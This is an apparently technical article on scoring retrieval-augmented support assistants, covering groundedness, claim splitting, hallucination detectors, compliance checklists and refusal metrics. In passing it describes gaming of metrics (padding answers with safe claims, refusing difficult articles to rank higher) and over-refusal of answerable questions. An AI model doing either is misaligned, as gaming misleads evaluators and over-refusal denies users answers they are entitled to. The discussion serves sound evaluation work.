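A model can raise its share of supported claims without removing any invented ones by adding claims that are certain to pass. If the assistant adds six more correct facts from the article or from others in the context, its score rises from 3 ÷ 4 to 9 ÷ 10. An answer with one unsupported claim reaches a share of *t* once it has 1 ÷ (1 − *t*) claims in total, so 20 claims are enough for 0.95. Repeating a fact in other words raises the share just as much unless the judge removes duplicates. A team that keeps whichever prompt scores highest may end up with a wordier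 assistant without intending to.

Padding doesn't affect the count or the pass/fail result, but a model can satisfy all three measures by copying the source. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that a system which simply repeats the source would technically avoid hallucination. Langfuse gives the example of a customer who asks how long they have to return an item and gets the grounded but useless reply "our refund policy covers orders". A groundedness score therefore needs to be paired with a score for whether the reply answers the question. Murugaraj and colleagues, for instance, break the question into aspects and measure the share that the answer covers.

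All three measures also treat an invented price like an invented router colour, and weighting claims by severity addresses this. Suppose the company gives prices a weight of 5 and everything else a weight of 1. The weighted share for the £50 answer is then 3 ÷ (3 + 5) = 0.375, compared with 0.75 before. Padding the answer with safe claims still raises the score, though more slowly, and six more would bring it to 9 ÷ 14, or 0.64. Adding up the weights of the unsupported claims instead avoids this, because the penalty stays at 5 however many supported claims the answer contains.

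Severity is easier to judge from the subject of a claim than from the harm it might do. Two people will usually agree on whether a claim states a price, a deadline or a promise.

### Microsoft's five-point scale

Some tools use the judge to grade the whole response instead of checking a list of claims. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators*, part of its Foundry documentation, describes a groundedness evaluator that scores each response from 1 to 5. The operator supplies a GPT model to act as judge. A response passes if its score reaches a threshold, which is 3 by default.

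| Score | Meaning in the documentation | Result at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very poor | Fail |
| 2 | Not defined | Fail |
| 3 | Not defined | Pass |
| 4 | Not defined | Pass |
| 5 | Excellent | Pass |

The same general scale also covers relevance and completeness, and only its lowest and highest scores have descriptions. It is therefore unclear whether the £50 answer should get a 2, which fails, or a 3, which passes. The sample output gives a 4 to a response described as "well-grounded in the provided context without fabricating content", so it is also unclear what a 5 would require.

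Langfuse objects to graded scales for this reason, and recommends giving each claim a yes-or-no verdict and calculating the score from those verdicts. It adds that when a judge is asked for an overall rating, the scores drift between runs and don't show what failed. An operator who prefers the five-point scale can reduce the problem by writing the missing definitions, such as a rule that an answer with any invented price scores at most 2. Microsoft also offers a stricter evaluator, Groundedness Pro, which returns true if the response is strictly consistent with the context and false otherwise. It was still in preview when the documentation was written.

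### True but unsupported claims

The context does not support the claim that Paris has a population of ten million, but the claim may be true. The figure is roughly right for the greater urban area and far too high for the city itself, so a judge who wanted to excuse true additions would first have to decide which of the two "Paris" referred to.

One argument for penalising all unsupported claims is that it keeps the judge to a question it can answer from the passages. The argument against is that some additions help the reader and do no harm. For example, a customer may need to be told that a router is the box that connects a home to the internet, and help articles are unlikely to say so. A strict penalty also pushes the model towards copying the passages.

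In FaithBench, a set of 750 human-annotated summaries by ten language models, annotators labeled a hallucination "benign" if it was absent from the article but backed by general knowledge, and "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or was unsupported. They used "questionable" when they could not decide. Agreement between annotators was low on the benign and questionable cases, so exempting true additions makes the scores less consistent even when people do the scoring.

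How evaluators treat these labels also affects which model looks best. When Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten models by the human annotations, the order changed depending on whether they counted unwanted, benign or questionable hallucinations. The original FaithBench evaluation grouped benign summaries with the consistent ones. Tamber and colleagues left them out of their main comparison of detectors, but counted them as hallucinated when they tested the judge for their leaderboard. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these rules produced it.

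A sensible rule for a company assistant is to require support for any claim about the company's products, prices and terms, but not for explanations of ordinary words.

### Inference and arithmetic

An answer often has to go a little beyond the wording of the passages. The article does not mention ten days, but the customer did, and ten is less than 14. A useful test is whether the claim could be false even if everything in the passages and the customer's question is true. "The fee is £50" could be, so it is unsupported, whereas "Ten days is in time" follows from the article and the question together.

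The test rejects too much if it is applied strictly. The article does not specify when the 14 days begin. If they run from the order and the customer is counting from the day the engineer came, even "ten days is in time" could be false. The article also refers to "equipment", and a judge needs some general knowledge to accept that this includes the router. So the rubric can ban outside facts, but not all outside knowledge. Worked examples from the company's own articles will help a judge more here than another general rule.

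The assistant's instructions also matter. Vectara, which sells RAG software, tells each model in its leaderboard tests to summarise a passage and adds "Do not infer." That rule is reasonable for a summary, but it would prevent a support assistant that recites the 14-day limit from telling the customer that ten days is in time.

### Support spread over several passages

Sometimes it takes several passages together to support a claim. Suppose one article states that customers on the Basic plan receive a Model A router, and another states that the charge for an unreturned Model A is £50. An assistant is then right to tell a Basic customer that the charge for not returning their router is £50. A judge who compares this claim with one passage at a time may mark it unsupported, because neither passage mentions both the plan and the charge.

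The design of some earlier detectors made them prone to this error. SummaC (2022) compared individual sentences of the document and the summary, then combined the scores, and AlignScore (2023) processed the source in chunks. Langfuse's code gives the judge all the passages at once, so the judge can connect them but has a longer and harder reading task.

A judge that reads all the passages together can combine facts that don't belong together. If the £50 charge appeared in an article about business customers, it would not support a claim about someone with a home connection. If one passage gives the fee as £50 and another as £40, a judge that stops at the first match will label either figure as supported. The rubric should require the judge to look for contradictions before accepting a claim.

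### Errors in splitting

The judge can only check the claims on its list, so a mistake in splitting affects the score. Suppose the assistant writes "A £50 fee may apply if you do not return the equipment." Splitting this sentence in two gives one supported claim and one unsupported claim. A lenient judge may pass the whole sentence if it isn't split, because it is mostly right. Murugaraj and colleagues prevent this by failing any partly unsupported claim.

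The number of claims also depends on how finely the judge divides the reply. In the bad reply from the first section, "we will charge you £50" can count as one claim, which gives a score of 0.25, or as two (that there will be a charge, and how much it will be), which gives 0.2. Merging or dividing supported claims also changes the score, but not the number of unsupported claims.

Other errors in splitting a reply into claims change its meaning. "It is £50" cannot be checked without the sentence about the fee. "A fee may apply", without the condition about returning equipment, is broader than what the assistant wrote. Omitting a claim is the worst error, because leaving out the £50 raises the score from 0.75 to a perfect 1. It helps to have the judge replace pronouns, keep conditions attached and copy the original sentence beside each claim, so that a person can compare the list with the reply.

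### Small detectors and prompted judges

Instead of an LLM judge, a scorer can use a small model trained to check groundedness. These models grew out of research on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The model takes the context and a claim (or a whole answer) and returns a number.

Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) returns a score from 0 to 1, and Vectara's leaderboard counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. The open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has only 110 million parameters, so running it on every reply takes little compute. MiniCheck, another family of detectors, was trained partly on errors that its developers had GPT-4 write, because human-labelled examples were scarce.

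Tamber and colleagues tested these detectors and several prompted judges on four sets of human-labelled summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector catches and the share of good ones that it passes. Guessing gives 50%. For the claim-by-claim test, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, split the summaries into claims. The results, from 2025, are averages over the four sets.

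| Detector | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million parameters) | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa-L (355 million) | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion) | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini-high | 72.1% | 76.2% |

Splitting helped the two smallest detectors, but the larger ones did better with the whole summary. This seems to conflict with Langfuse's advice to work claim by claim, although Langfuse was arguing against ratings from 1 to 5, and here the verdict on the whole summary was yes or no. The prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini-high also differed between the two columns, so splitting may not explain the whole gap. If it explains part of the gap, false alarms are a likely cause, since they accumulate over a list of claims. A team could judge the whole answer to decide pass or fail and use the list of claims to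 find the fault.

FaithBench was the hardest of the four sets. On whole summaries, HHEM's balanced accuracy was 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. That figure is somewhat unfair to HHEM, because FaithBench selected articles on which HHEM and other detectors disagreed.

More recent figures also suggest that some detectors miss many hallucinations. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* (2026), a table on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a Vectara detector with a precision of 100% and a recall of 26.9%, meaning that every answer it flagged was hallucinated but it found only about a quarter of the hallucinated answers. Another method, RT4CHART, had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 71.8%. A detector with high precision and low recall is useful for picking out replies to review, but not for estimating how often an assistant hallucinates. If 20% of replies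 were hallucinated, a detector with the Vectara detector's precision and recall would flag only about 5%.

### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues propose FaithJudge, which gives an LLM judge other models' summaries of an article, with mistakes annotated by humans. The annotations mark the hallucinated words, point to the relevant part of the source and give a label such as "unwanted" or "benign". The judge uses these examples to decide whether a new summary of the same article is consistent with it.

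FaithBench is well suited to testing this idea because each of its 75 articles has ten annotated summaries. The researchers showed the judge nine of them and asked for a verdict on the tenth. With o3-mini-high as the judge, this method, FaithJudge, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without examples, which used the same model. Majority votes among several models reached only about 80% to 81%. FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones (87%). Adding more examples made it catch more hallucinations but also raise slightly more false alarms.

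Tamber and colleagues also used RAGTruth, an older set of annotated responses that includes answers to questions. On those answers, the examples raised o3-mini-high's balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4%, a much smaller gain than on FaithBench. Of their tests, this one is closest to what a support assistant does.

FaithJudge was bad at identifying benign additions, which are true but unsupported. When it had three labels to choose from, it labeled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries correctly, marking 51 as consistent and 23 as unwanted. The researchers therefore use it only for yes-or-no verdicts. A team that wants to penalize harmless additions less shouldn't rely on a judge like this to identify them.

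It can also be very literal. In one case it failed a summary by xAI's Grok-3 of a news story about a Chinese chemical plant, partly because the summary changed "reportedly carcinogenic" to "carcinogenic". It also flagged the statement that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen", because Xiamen was only the intended site. But the story describes the local government's decision to "relocate the factory", so many readers would accept the summary's wording.

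The method's main drawback is that people have to annotate several answers for every source in the test, so it suits a fixed set of test questions better than live conversations. A company with 100 test questions and five answers to each would have to annotate 500 answers, and revise some of those annotations whenever an article changed.

### Leaderboard figures

Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) ranked 46 models as of July 2025, using o3-mini-high as the judge. Each rate is the percentage of responses that the judge rejected, regardless of how many unsupported claims they contained. The overall rate also covers two other tasks: additional summarization and writing descriptions of businesses from structured data.

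| Model | Overall | FaithBench summaries | RAGTruth questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% | 19.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% | 36.1% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 14.1% | 38.9% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9% | 44.4% | 5.8% |
| o4-mini (high) | 29.9% | 54.2% | 18.0% |

General ability did not predict these results well. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest model in the table, did better than o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. Small differences mean little because there were only 139 questions, and the gap between the two Gemini models comes from just two answers. The rates probably overstate how often the models hallucinate on ordinary material, because FaithBench consists of difficult cases and, for the RAGTruth tasks, the researchers removed every source on which none of the original models had hallucinated.

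Vectara's separate HHEM leaderboard moved to a harder set of more than 7,700 articles in November 2025, some up to 32,000 tokens long. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. The two leaderboards use different detectors and different texts, so their percentages are not comparable. Newer models have since replaced those at the top of both.

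The HHEM rate covers only the articles that a model summarised. Vectara publishes the share of articles summarised alongside the rate, because a model could otherwise rank higher by refusing the difficult ones.

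## Scoring departures from the system prompt

A reply can pass every groundedness check and still break the operator's rules. The scorer measures compliance by turning the system prompt into a checklist, deciding which items apply to each question, and marking each of those as met or broken.

### Turning the broadband rules into a checklist

Some rules contain more than one requirement. The fifth broadband rule requires the assistant both to say that the articles do not cover the question and to offer a human. A reply can do one without the other, so each needs its own item. The groundedness check already covers rule 1, "answer only from the articles", which leaves five items. The table applies them to the two bad replies from the first section.

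| Requirement | Applies when | Checked by | Bad reply on cancelling | Bad reply on Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the article | The articles answer the question | Program | Broken | Does not apply |
| Is under 80 words | Always | Program | Met | Met |
| Promises no refund | Always | Judge | Broken | Met |
| Says the articles do not cover the question | The articles do not answer the question | Judge | Does not apply | Broken |
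| Offers a human | The articles do not answer the question | Judge | Does not apply | Broken |

The second column depends on the label someone gave the question beforehand, not on what the assistant did. Otherwise, an assistant could avoid the rule about naming an article by not using an article.

A program can count words and search for an article's title with the same result every time, but it is much worse at recognising a promise. A search for "refund" would catch "we will refund your first month" but also flag "I cannot promise a refund", so checking for promises requires a judge.

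A program, rather than an LLM judge, should check instructions that require counting. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing tasks with up to ten simple instructions, such as length limits and required keywords. With five instructions, a program found that 57.4% of replies met them all, while GPT-4o, acting as judge, put the figure at 81.5%. Newer judges may count better, but a program is still cheaper. Judges also disagree with each other. In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three models judged the same replies against rules on things like tone and audience. Changing the judge moved a model's score by five to nine points but hardly changed the ranking of models.

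The checklist can be wrong. The annotation guide in *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of judges, lists five kinds of error: vague items, missing items, items that no longer apply in the conversation, invented items, and items that misstate the original instruction. Misstatements are easy to make. For example, if "promise no refunds" becomes "do not mention refunds", a reply that correctly says a fee is non-refundable will fail.

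### Rules that do not apply

The scorer can leave an inapplicable requirement out of the count or treat it as met. The bad reply on cancelling met one of its three applicable requirements, or 33%. If the two requirements about uncovered questions also count as met, the same reply gets three out of five, or 60%. Leaving out inapplicable requirements is better, because otherwise an operator can raise the score by adding requirements that seldom apply.

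Prohibitions cause a milder version of this problem. The instruction "Do not promise refunds" always applies, but a reply about using a router in Spain will almost never break it. The pass rate on questions about money is therefore a better measure of whether the model follows the instruction than the pass rate on all questions.

It is safer to settle which rules apply before the judge sees the reply. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) break each of an organisation's rules into a trigger (when it applies), a scope (which part of the reply it governs) and an effect (what it requires or forbids). The rule "Do not give medical advice", for instance, has no stated trigger. For each test question, they then write a short list of what the reply must include and avoid, and the judge checks the reply against it.

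They tested this on 200 replies that people had labelled, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. When the judge had the organisation's full set of rules and had to work out which ones mattered, it agreed with the human labels 56.5% of the time and found only 26% of the faulty replies. With the short list, it agreed 80.5% of the time and found 70% of the faulty replies. In both cases, about 95% of the replies it marked as faulty were faulty. A judge that reads the whole system prompt is therefore likely to make an assistant look more compliant than it is.

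### Loose and strict scores

The item verdicts can become a score in two ways. The loose score is the share of applicable requirements that the reply met. The strict score is 1 if the reply met all of them and 0 otherwise. If sⱼ is 1 when the reply met requirement j and 0 when it did not, then for n requirements:

loose = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

strict = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

The score for a whole test is the average of its replies' scores. The bad reply about cancelling has a loose score of 0.33, the bad reply about Spain has 0.5, and both have a strict score of 0.

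The loose score behaves like the share of supported claims in groundedness scoring, and the strict score behaves like the pass/fail verdict. An operator can raise the loose score by adding easy rules, such as a ban on emojis. Adding rules also lowers the strict score, even if the assistant follows each rule equally well, so strict scores are not comparable between prompts with different numbers of rules.

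### A test with faulty retrieval

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun et al., 2026) reports the largest gap between the two scores in a RAG setting. The researchers, who work at China Mobile, began with 491 questions from Chinese companies' logs, covering energy, medicine, law, finance, Communist Party administration and web search. They used these to build 983 test items, each consisting of a question, instructions and retrieved documents.

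Every item has one of three retrieval faults:

| Fault | Items | Occurred naturally | What the model is given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 447 | 447 | Irrelevant documents on similar topics |
| Knowledge gap | 227 | 12 | Related documents that do not contain enough to answer |
| Factual conflict | 309 | 27 | Documents that contradict each other |

The instructions also fall into three kinds. Persona rules set the model's role and audience. Output rules cover format, content, order, style and what to leave out. Knowledge interaction protocols, as the paper calls them, cover how the model should treat its evidence, for instance by citing it, reporting a gap or presenting both sides of a conflict. One legal item has 12 instructions, which include using a numbered list, citing at least two laws, avoiding emojis, and giving a fixed sentence if the documents don't contain the answer.

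Programs checked the structural rules, and Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, judged the rest. Its instructions were fairly lenient, since a rule counted as met if the reply had only minor flaws. To test the judge, two experts labelled 150 samples and settled their disagreements. The judge matched the agreed labels 88% of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weakest on strict adherence, at 86% and a kappa of 0.68. (For recognising conflicts, the paper gives 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.93, but kappa cannot be higher than the raw agreement on the same labels.)

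The researchers tested 13 models, most of them from 2025 and since superseded. On the noisy items, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open model from Alibaba, had the highest loose score, 83.8%, and the highest strict score, 26.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the most grounded answers, with 76.8% of its claims supported, so an operator who measured only groundedness would have picked it. But its strict score was only 19.5%, which means it broke at least one rule in about four out of five replies.

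On the knowledge gaps, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer 42.7% of the time, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined only 6.6% of the time. On the factual conflicts, DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the contradiction in 44.3% of its replies, and GPT-4.1 did so in 18.5%.

Only some items included an explicit rule for the fault being tested, such as "if the documents conflict, present both". All 13 models recognised conflicts significantly more often when they had such a rule, but a rule about gaps significantly changed refusals for only two of them. Miao and colleagues suggest that this is because a contradiction is visible in the documents, whereas to recognise a gap the model has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient without relying on its own knowledge. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the items with a rule and those without were different questions. Still, it is a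 reason to doubt that including the broadband company's fifth rule in the prompt will be enough to produce refusals.

### How much of the gap is arithmetic

Miao and colleagues interpret the gap between the per-rule score of 83.8% and the strict score of 26.8% as a failure of "orchestration", in which models can follow rules one at a time but cannot coordinate them. A large gap would appear even without this failure. If a model keeps each rule independently with probability p, it keeps all n rules with probability pⁿ. At 83.8% per rule, the strict score would fall to 26.8% with about 7.5 rules.

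The paper's appendix reports an average of 8.40 rules per question. If failures were independent, the strict score would be 0.838^8.4, or 22.7%, which is lower than the model's actual score. The same is true of other models in the test.

| Model | Loose score | Strict score | Strict score if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 83.8% | 26.8% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 26.5% | 22.4% |
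| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 25.3% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.1% | 21.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0% | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5% | 12.3% | 9.4% |

Arithmetic alone predicts a gap of 61 points for the top model, which is enough to account for all of the 57 points observed. The actual scores are probably a little higher than predicted because some questions have fewer rules, and because a model that breaks one rule in a reply tends to break others too. Using separate pass rates for the three kinds of rule raises the top model's predicted score to 24.0%, which is closer to its actual score.

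Adding rules can still make a model less likely to follow each one. The 83.8% comes from replies in which the model had about eight rules to follow, and it might have followed each rule more often if given that rule alone. Harada and colleagues tested this with models from 2024 and 2025. They predicted how often a model would follow all of ten instructions by multiplying its success rates for the individual instructions. The predictions were off by an average of 34 percentage points when those rates were measured on one instruction at a time, but by only 2 when they were measured with the other nine present. Extra instructions therefore hurt performance by lowering the success rate of each instruction. In a coding test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time when there were five others. Miao and colleagues did not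 test rules singly, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the 16% failure rate per rule is due to the presence of other rules.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models one to twelve rules at a time and used a program to check whether they followed each one. Failures on different rules were almost uncorrelated (0.067 on average), but each added rule lowered the average pass rate per rule by about 8%. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, followed all its rules more than half the time until it was given seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

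In one of the paper's headline results, the average pass rate per rule with eight rules was 40.7% and the strict score was 5.7%, but raising 40.7% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%. The strict score is higher because the figures pool models of very different ability. For example, if one model keeps each rule 80% of the time and another never keeps any, the pair average 40% per rule but 8.4% for all eight. The calculation has to be done separately for each model, as in the table above.

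The practical remedy is to improve the rules the model breaks most often, or remove some. Vasileva found that having a model plan its answer first did not help, and that letting it correct itself or make five attempts got it to follow only one or two more rules. The broadband company could also have its software handle some rules instead of the model, for instance by adding the article's title to each reply.

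### Scores on longer system prompts

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models follow system prompts without retrieved documents. Experts wrote 507 conversations, averaging 11 turns, and a rubric for each with about ten criteria for the final reply. The test includes only conversations in which a model had broken an instruction, so it is harder than ordinary use. OpenAI's o3-mini judged each criterion, and a reply passed only if it met them all. GPT-5 passed 72.8% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 67.3%, GPT-4.1 59.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 53.8%.

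If failures were independent, GPT-5's strict score would correspond to a pass rate of about 97% on each criterion. A model could fail one conversation in four and still follow 97% of its instructions, so a report should give both scores and the number of rules. All four models have successors.

Following the system prompt can also make a model's answers less accurate. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that accept images as well as text. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the best overall adherence, at 36.2%. Adding a system message made every model less accurate at the underlying task, and Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 83.1 to 52.4. Weaker models sometimes appeared to lose little accuracy, but only because they ignored the system message. An evaluation of compliance therefore needs to score correctness too.

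### Rules that pull against each other

The arithmetic assumes that following one rule does not make another harder to follow, but company rules often interfere with each other. One rule may allow a food company's chatbot to describe its products while another forbids personal medical advice. A customer with diabetes who asks about a lunch product should get the product information but no advice on whether to eat it.

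Liu, Hu and colleagues built their test around requests like this. They generated 30 imaginary companies with a total of 882 rules, put each company's rules in a system prompt, and wrote 900 questions that each involved at least two rules. For five models, they also tested the rules in each question one at a time. Error rates were 2.4–4.2% on single rules and 15.9–49.3% on the combined questions. With an average of 2.6 rules per question, independent failures would produce error rates of only about 6–10%, so combining the rules causes most of the errors here, unlike in EnterpriseRAG.

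Across nine models, the error rate on combined questions averaged 33.1%. GPT-5.5 had the lowest at 15.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 18.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest at 49.3%. For most models, the hardest combination was a rule that allows them to give some information and a rule that requires a step first, such as checking a customer's identity. Models often gave the information before taking the step.

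These rates overstate the error rate in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the questions to test the boundaries between rules. When a model wrote questions from the companies' rules without guidance to target those boundaries, the error rate in a smaller test was 4.0%, compared with 31.9% for the full method. But requests that involve several rules are common. In 1,000 labelled cases from working chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one policy, and these went wrong about three times as often as the others.

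Sometimes no reply can satisfy both rules. Suppose the broadband company adds an article stating that customers who cancel within 14 days get their first payment back, and a customer asks whether this is true. "Answer only from the articles" now seems to require a yes, and "promise no refunds" seems to forbid it. A scorer who marks either reply wrong penalises the model for the operator's mistake. The operator should decide what the second rule means, then rewrite both the prompt and the checklist. For example, the rule could allow the assistant to describe the refund policy but not to promise a payment to a particular customer.

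Miao and colleagues avoid contradictory instructions by having a model find and remove them from each set. Xu and colleagues have a strong model attempt each task up to eight times and discard the task if no attempt meets every requirement. An operator can find conflicts the same way. If a strong model never meets every requirement for a question, a person should reread the rules before blaming the assistant. Vasileva instead includes 444 deliberately impossible tasks, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone", to find out which rule a model breaks. The results are useful, but failing such a task should not count against the model.

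### When the customer contradicts the operator

A customer may ask for an explanation of at least 300 words when the system prompt limits replies to 80. In a compliance check the operator's rule takes priority, so the reply passes only if it stays within 80 words. The checklist should state this, because a judge given the customer's request may otherwise mark a short reply as unhelpful.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests this kind of conflict in 99 scenarios, each at three levels of constraint. GPT-5.4 followed the system prompt in 98–100% of cases at every level, while the average over 32 models ranged from 78% to 93% across the levels. One level also required a prescribed refusal, so a model that refused the user's request in the wrong words still failed. The broadband company could score the refusal and its wording separately to find out which went wrong.

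### Rules of unequal weight

The loose score treats promising a refund the same as writing 85 words, although promising a refund is worse. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) train a support agent for a bank's referral programme using ten checks, each weighted between 0.1 and 0.5. Breaking a mandatory rule or disclosing restricted information carries the highest weight. The checks came from professional reviewers' comments on 674 of the agent's answers. The team kept a check only if the agent failed it in more than 5% of conversations and clearly more often than human staff did. This is a good way to shorten a checklist, but a rule the assistant rarely breaks may still belong on it if breaking it would have serious consequences.

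### Counting one fault twice

The broadband checklist omits Rule 1 because an operator who added the compliance and groundedness scores would otherwise count some faults twice. An invented £50 fee, for example, would lower both scores.

The legal example in EnterpriseRAG has this overlap, because one of its 12 instructions is to answer only from the supplied material and the paper also measures faithfulness. This does no harm while the two scores stay separate, but adding such scores can count the same answer more than once, as figures from Stoianov and colleagues show. Their judge, GPT-5.5, could flag an answer for using outside knowledge, distorting the evidence, contradicting it, or breaking a rule. For one version of the agent, the four rates were 6.0%, 10.2%, 0.2% and 12.2%. They add up to 28.6%, but the judge flagged only 13.6% of answers, so a flagged answer had about two flags on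 average. The team counts each flagged answer once and calls the result a hallucination rate, even though it includes answers that only broke a rule.

Counting each answer once prevents inflated counts but doesn't show what went wrong. Assigning each requirement to one criterion is better for an operator. In the team's training procedure, a separate judge checks whether the answer complies with the system prompt, regardless of whether the evidence supports it. This judge catches, for example, an agent that correctly finds a referrer's bonus but reveals it to the invited friend.

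A simple way to find overlaps is to ask whether a reply could fail either check while passing the other. Rule 1 fails this test because every unsupported claim breaks that rule. The refund rule passes, so it should stay. An invented router colour would be unsupported without breaking the refund rule. The promise in the bad reply on cancelling is both unsupported and forbidden, but it would still be forbidden if an article mentioned refunds. The operator may reasonably want to count such a promise under both headings, as long as the choice is deliberate.

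The first half of rule 5 has the same problem as rule 1. Saying that the articles do not cover the question is a refusal, so if refusals have their own score, it should come off the checklist too. The second half, offering a human, can stay until escalation has its own score.

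## Scoring refusals when the context holds no answer

For each question, scoring refusals requires knowing whether the context was sufficient and whether the assistant answered. Combining the two gives four possible outcomes.

| | Assistant answered | Assistant refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient context** | Answer (A) | Over-refusal (O) |
| **Insufficient context** | Missed refusal (M) | Correct refusal (C) |

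Each letter stands for the number of questions with that outcome. An answer in the top left cell can still be bad, because its claims may fail the groundedness check.

### Measuring both kinds of error

Most published results use some of these six measures:

- over-refusal rate = O ÷ (A + O)
- missed-refusal rate = M ÷ (M + C)
- precision = C ÷ (C + O), the share of refusals that were right
- recall = C ÷ (C + M), the share of necessary refusals that the assistant made
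- F1 = 2C ÷ (2C + O + M), which is high only if precision and recall both are
- balanced accuracy = ½ × [A ÷ (A + O) + C ÷ (C + M)], the average success rate on the two kinds of question

Suppose a test has 100 questions with sufficient context and 100 without. The table compares four assistants. The last one refuses 15 of the questions with sufficient context and 70 of those without.

| Assistant | Over-refusal | Missed refusal | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
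|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Never refuses | 0% | 100% | Undefined | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Refuses once, correctly | 0% | 99% | 100% | 1% | 2% | 50.5% |
| Refuses selectively | 15% | 30% | 82% | 70% | 76% | 77.5% |

The last assistant is the only one worth using, but on each of the first four measures, one of the others scores higher. It ranks first on both F1 and balanced accuracy, but F1 depends on the mix of questions. An assistant that always refuses would have an F1 of 95% if nine in ten questions had insufficient context, and 18% if one in ten did. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% in both cases.

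Some real models come close to these extremes. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on 1,451 questions about scientific papers. The search had found the necessary evidence for 1,200 of them and missed it for 251. The paper's balanced accuracy is stricter than the formula above because it counts an answer only if it is correct.

| Model | Correct answers, sufficient context | Correct refusals, insufficient context | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
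|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustAlign-8B | 9.7% | 97.6% | 24.9% | 53.6% |
| ARENA-8B | 69.2% | 0.4% | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| GRACE-Qwen3-4B | 74.3% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 74.6% |

ARENA-8B has much higher overall accuracy than TrustAlign-8B, but only because 83% of the questions were answerable. TrustAlign-8B has higher balanced accuracy. The third model is the team's own, and they trained it on other questions from the same dataset, so its lead may be smaller on other datasets.

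### Recognising a refusal

Keyword searches are as unreliable for detecting refusals as they are for detecting promises of refunds. A search for "cannot" would miss a refusal such as "our articles only deal with use at home". Scorers therefore usually have an LLM judge read the reply.

The hardest replies for a judge are those that decline and then answer anyway, such as "Our articles do not cover using the router abroad, but it should work anywhere in Spain." *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) has the judge record separately whether a reply abstains and whether it attempts an answer. A reply that only abstains is a full abstention, and one that does both is a partial abstention. When the researchers steered the model Qwen 3.5 towards abstaining, it abstained in 88% of replies, but only 28% were full abstentions and the other 60% were partial.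 *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, puts such mixed replies in a separate category called hedges.

A reply can also sound like a refusal while making a new claim. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on features added to the video game Minecraft after the retrieval documents' cut-off date. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and so provided none. The paper calls this a premise denial and does not count it as a correct abstention, because the model had no evidence that the item did not exist. The broadband assistant would make the same mistake if it said "we do not send engineers on Sundays" when the articles just don't list the days.

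The judge in this study matched the majority verdict of three human annotators on 96% of 70 responses. The disagreements were mainly over replies that put a sentence of abstention before a premise denial, so a rubric should specify which part takes priority. This choice also affects the results, since Thakur and colleagues' findings about newer models and about extended reasoning changed when they repeated their analysis with premise denials counted as abstentions.

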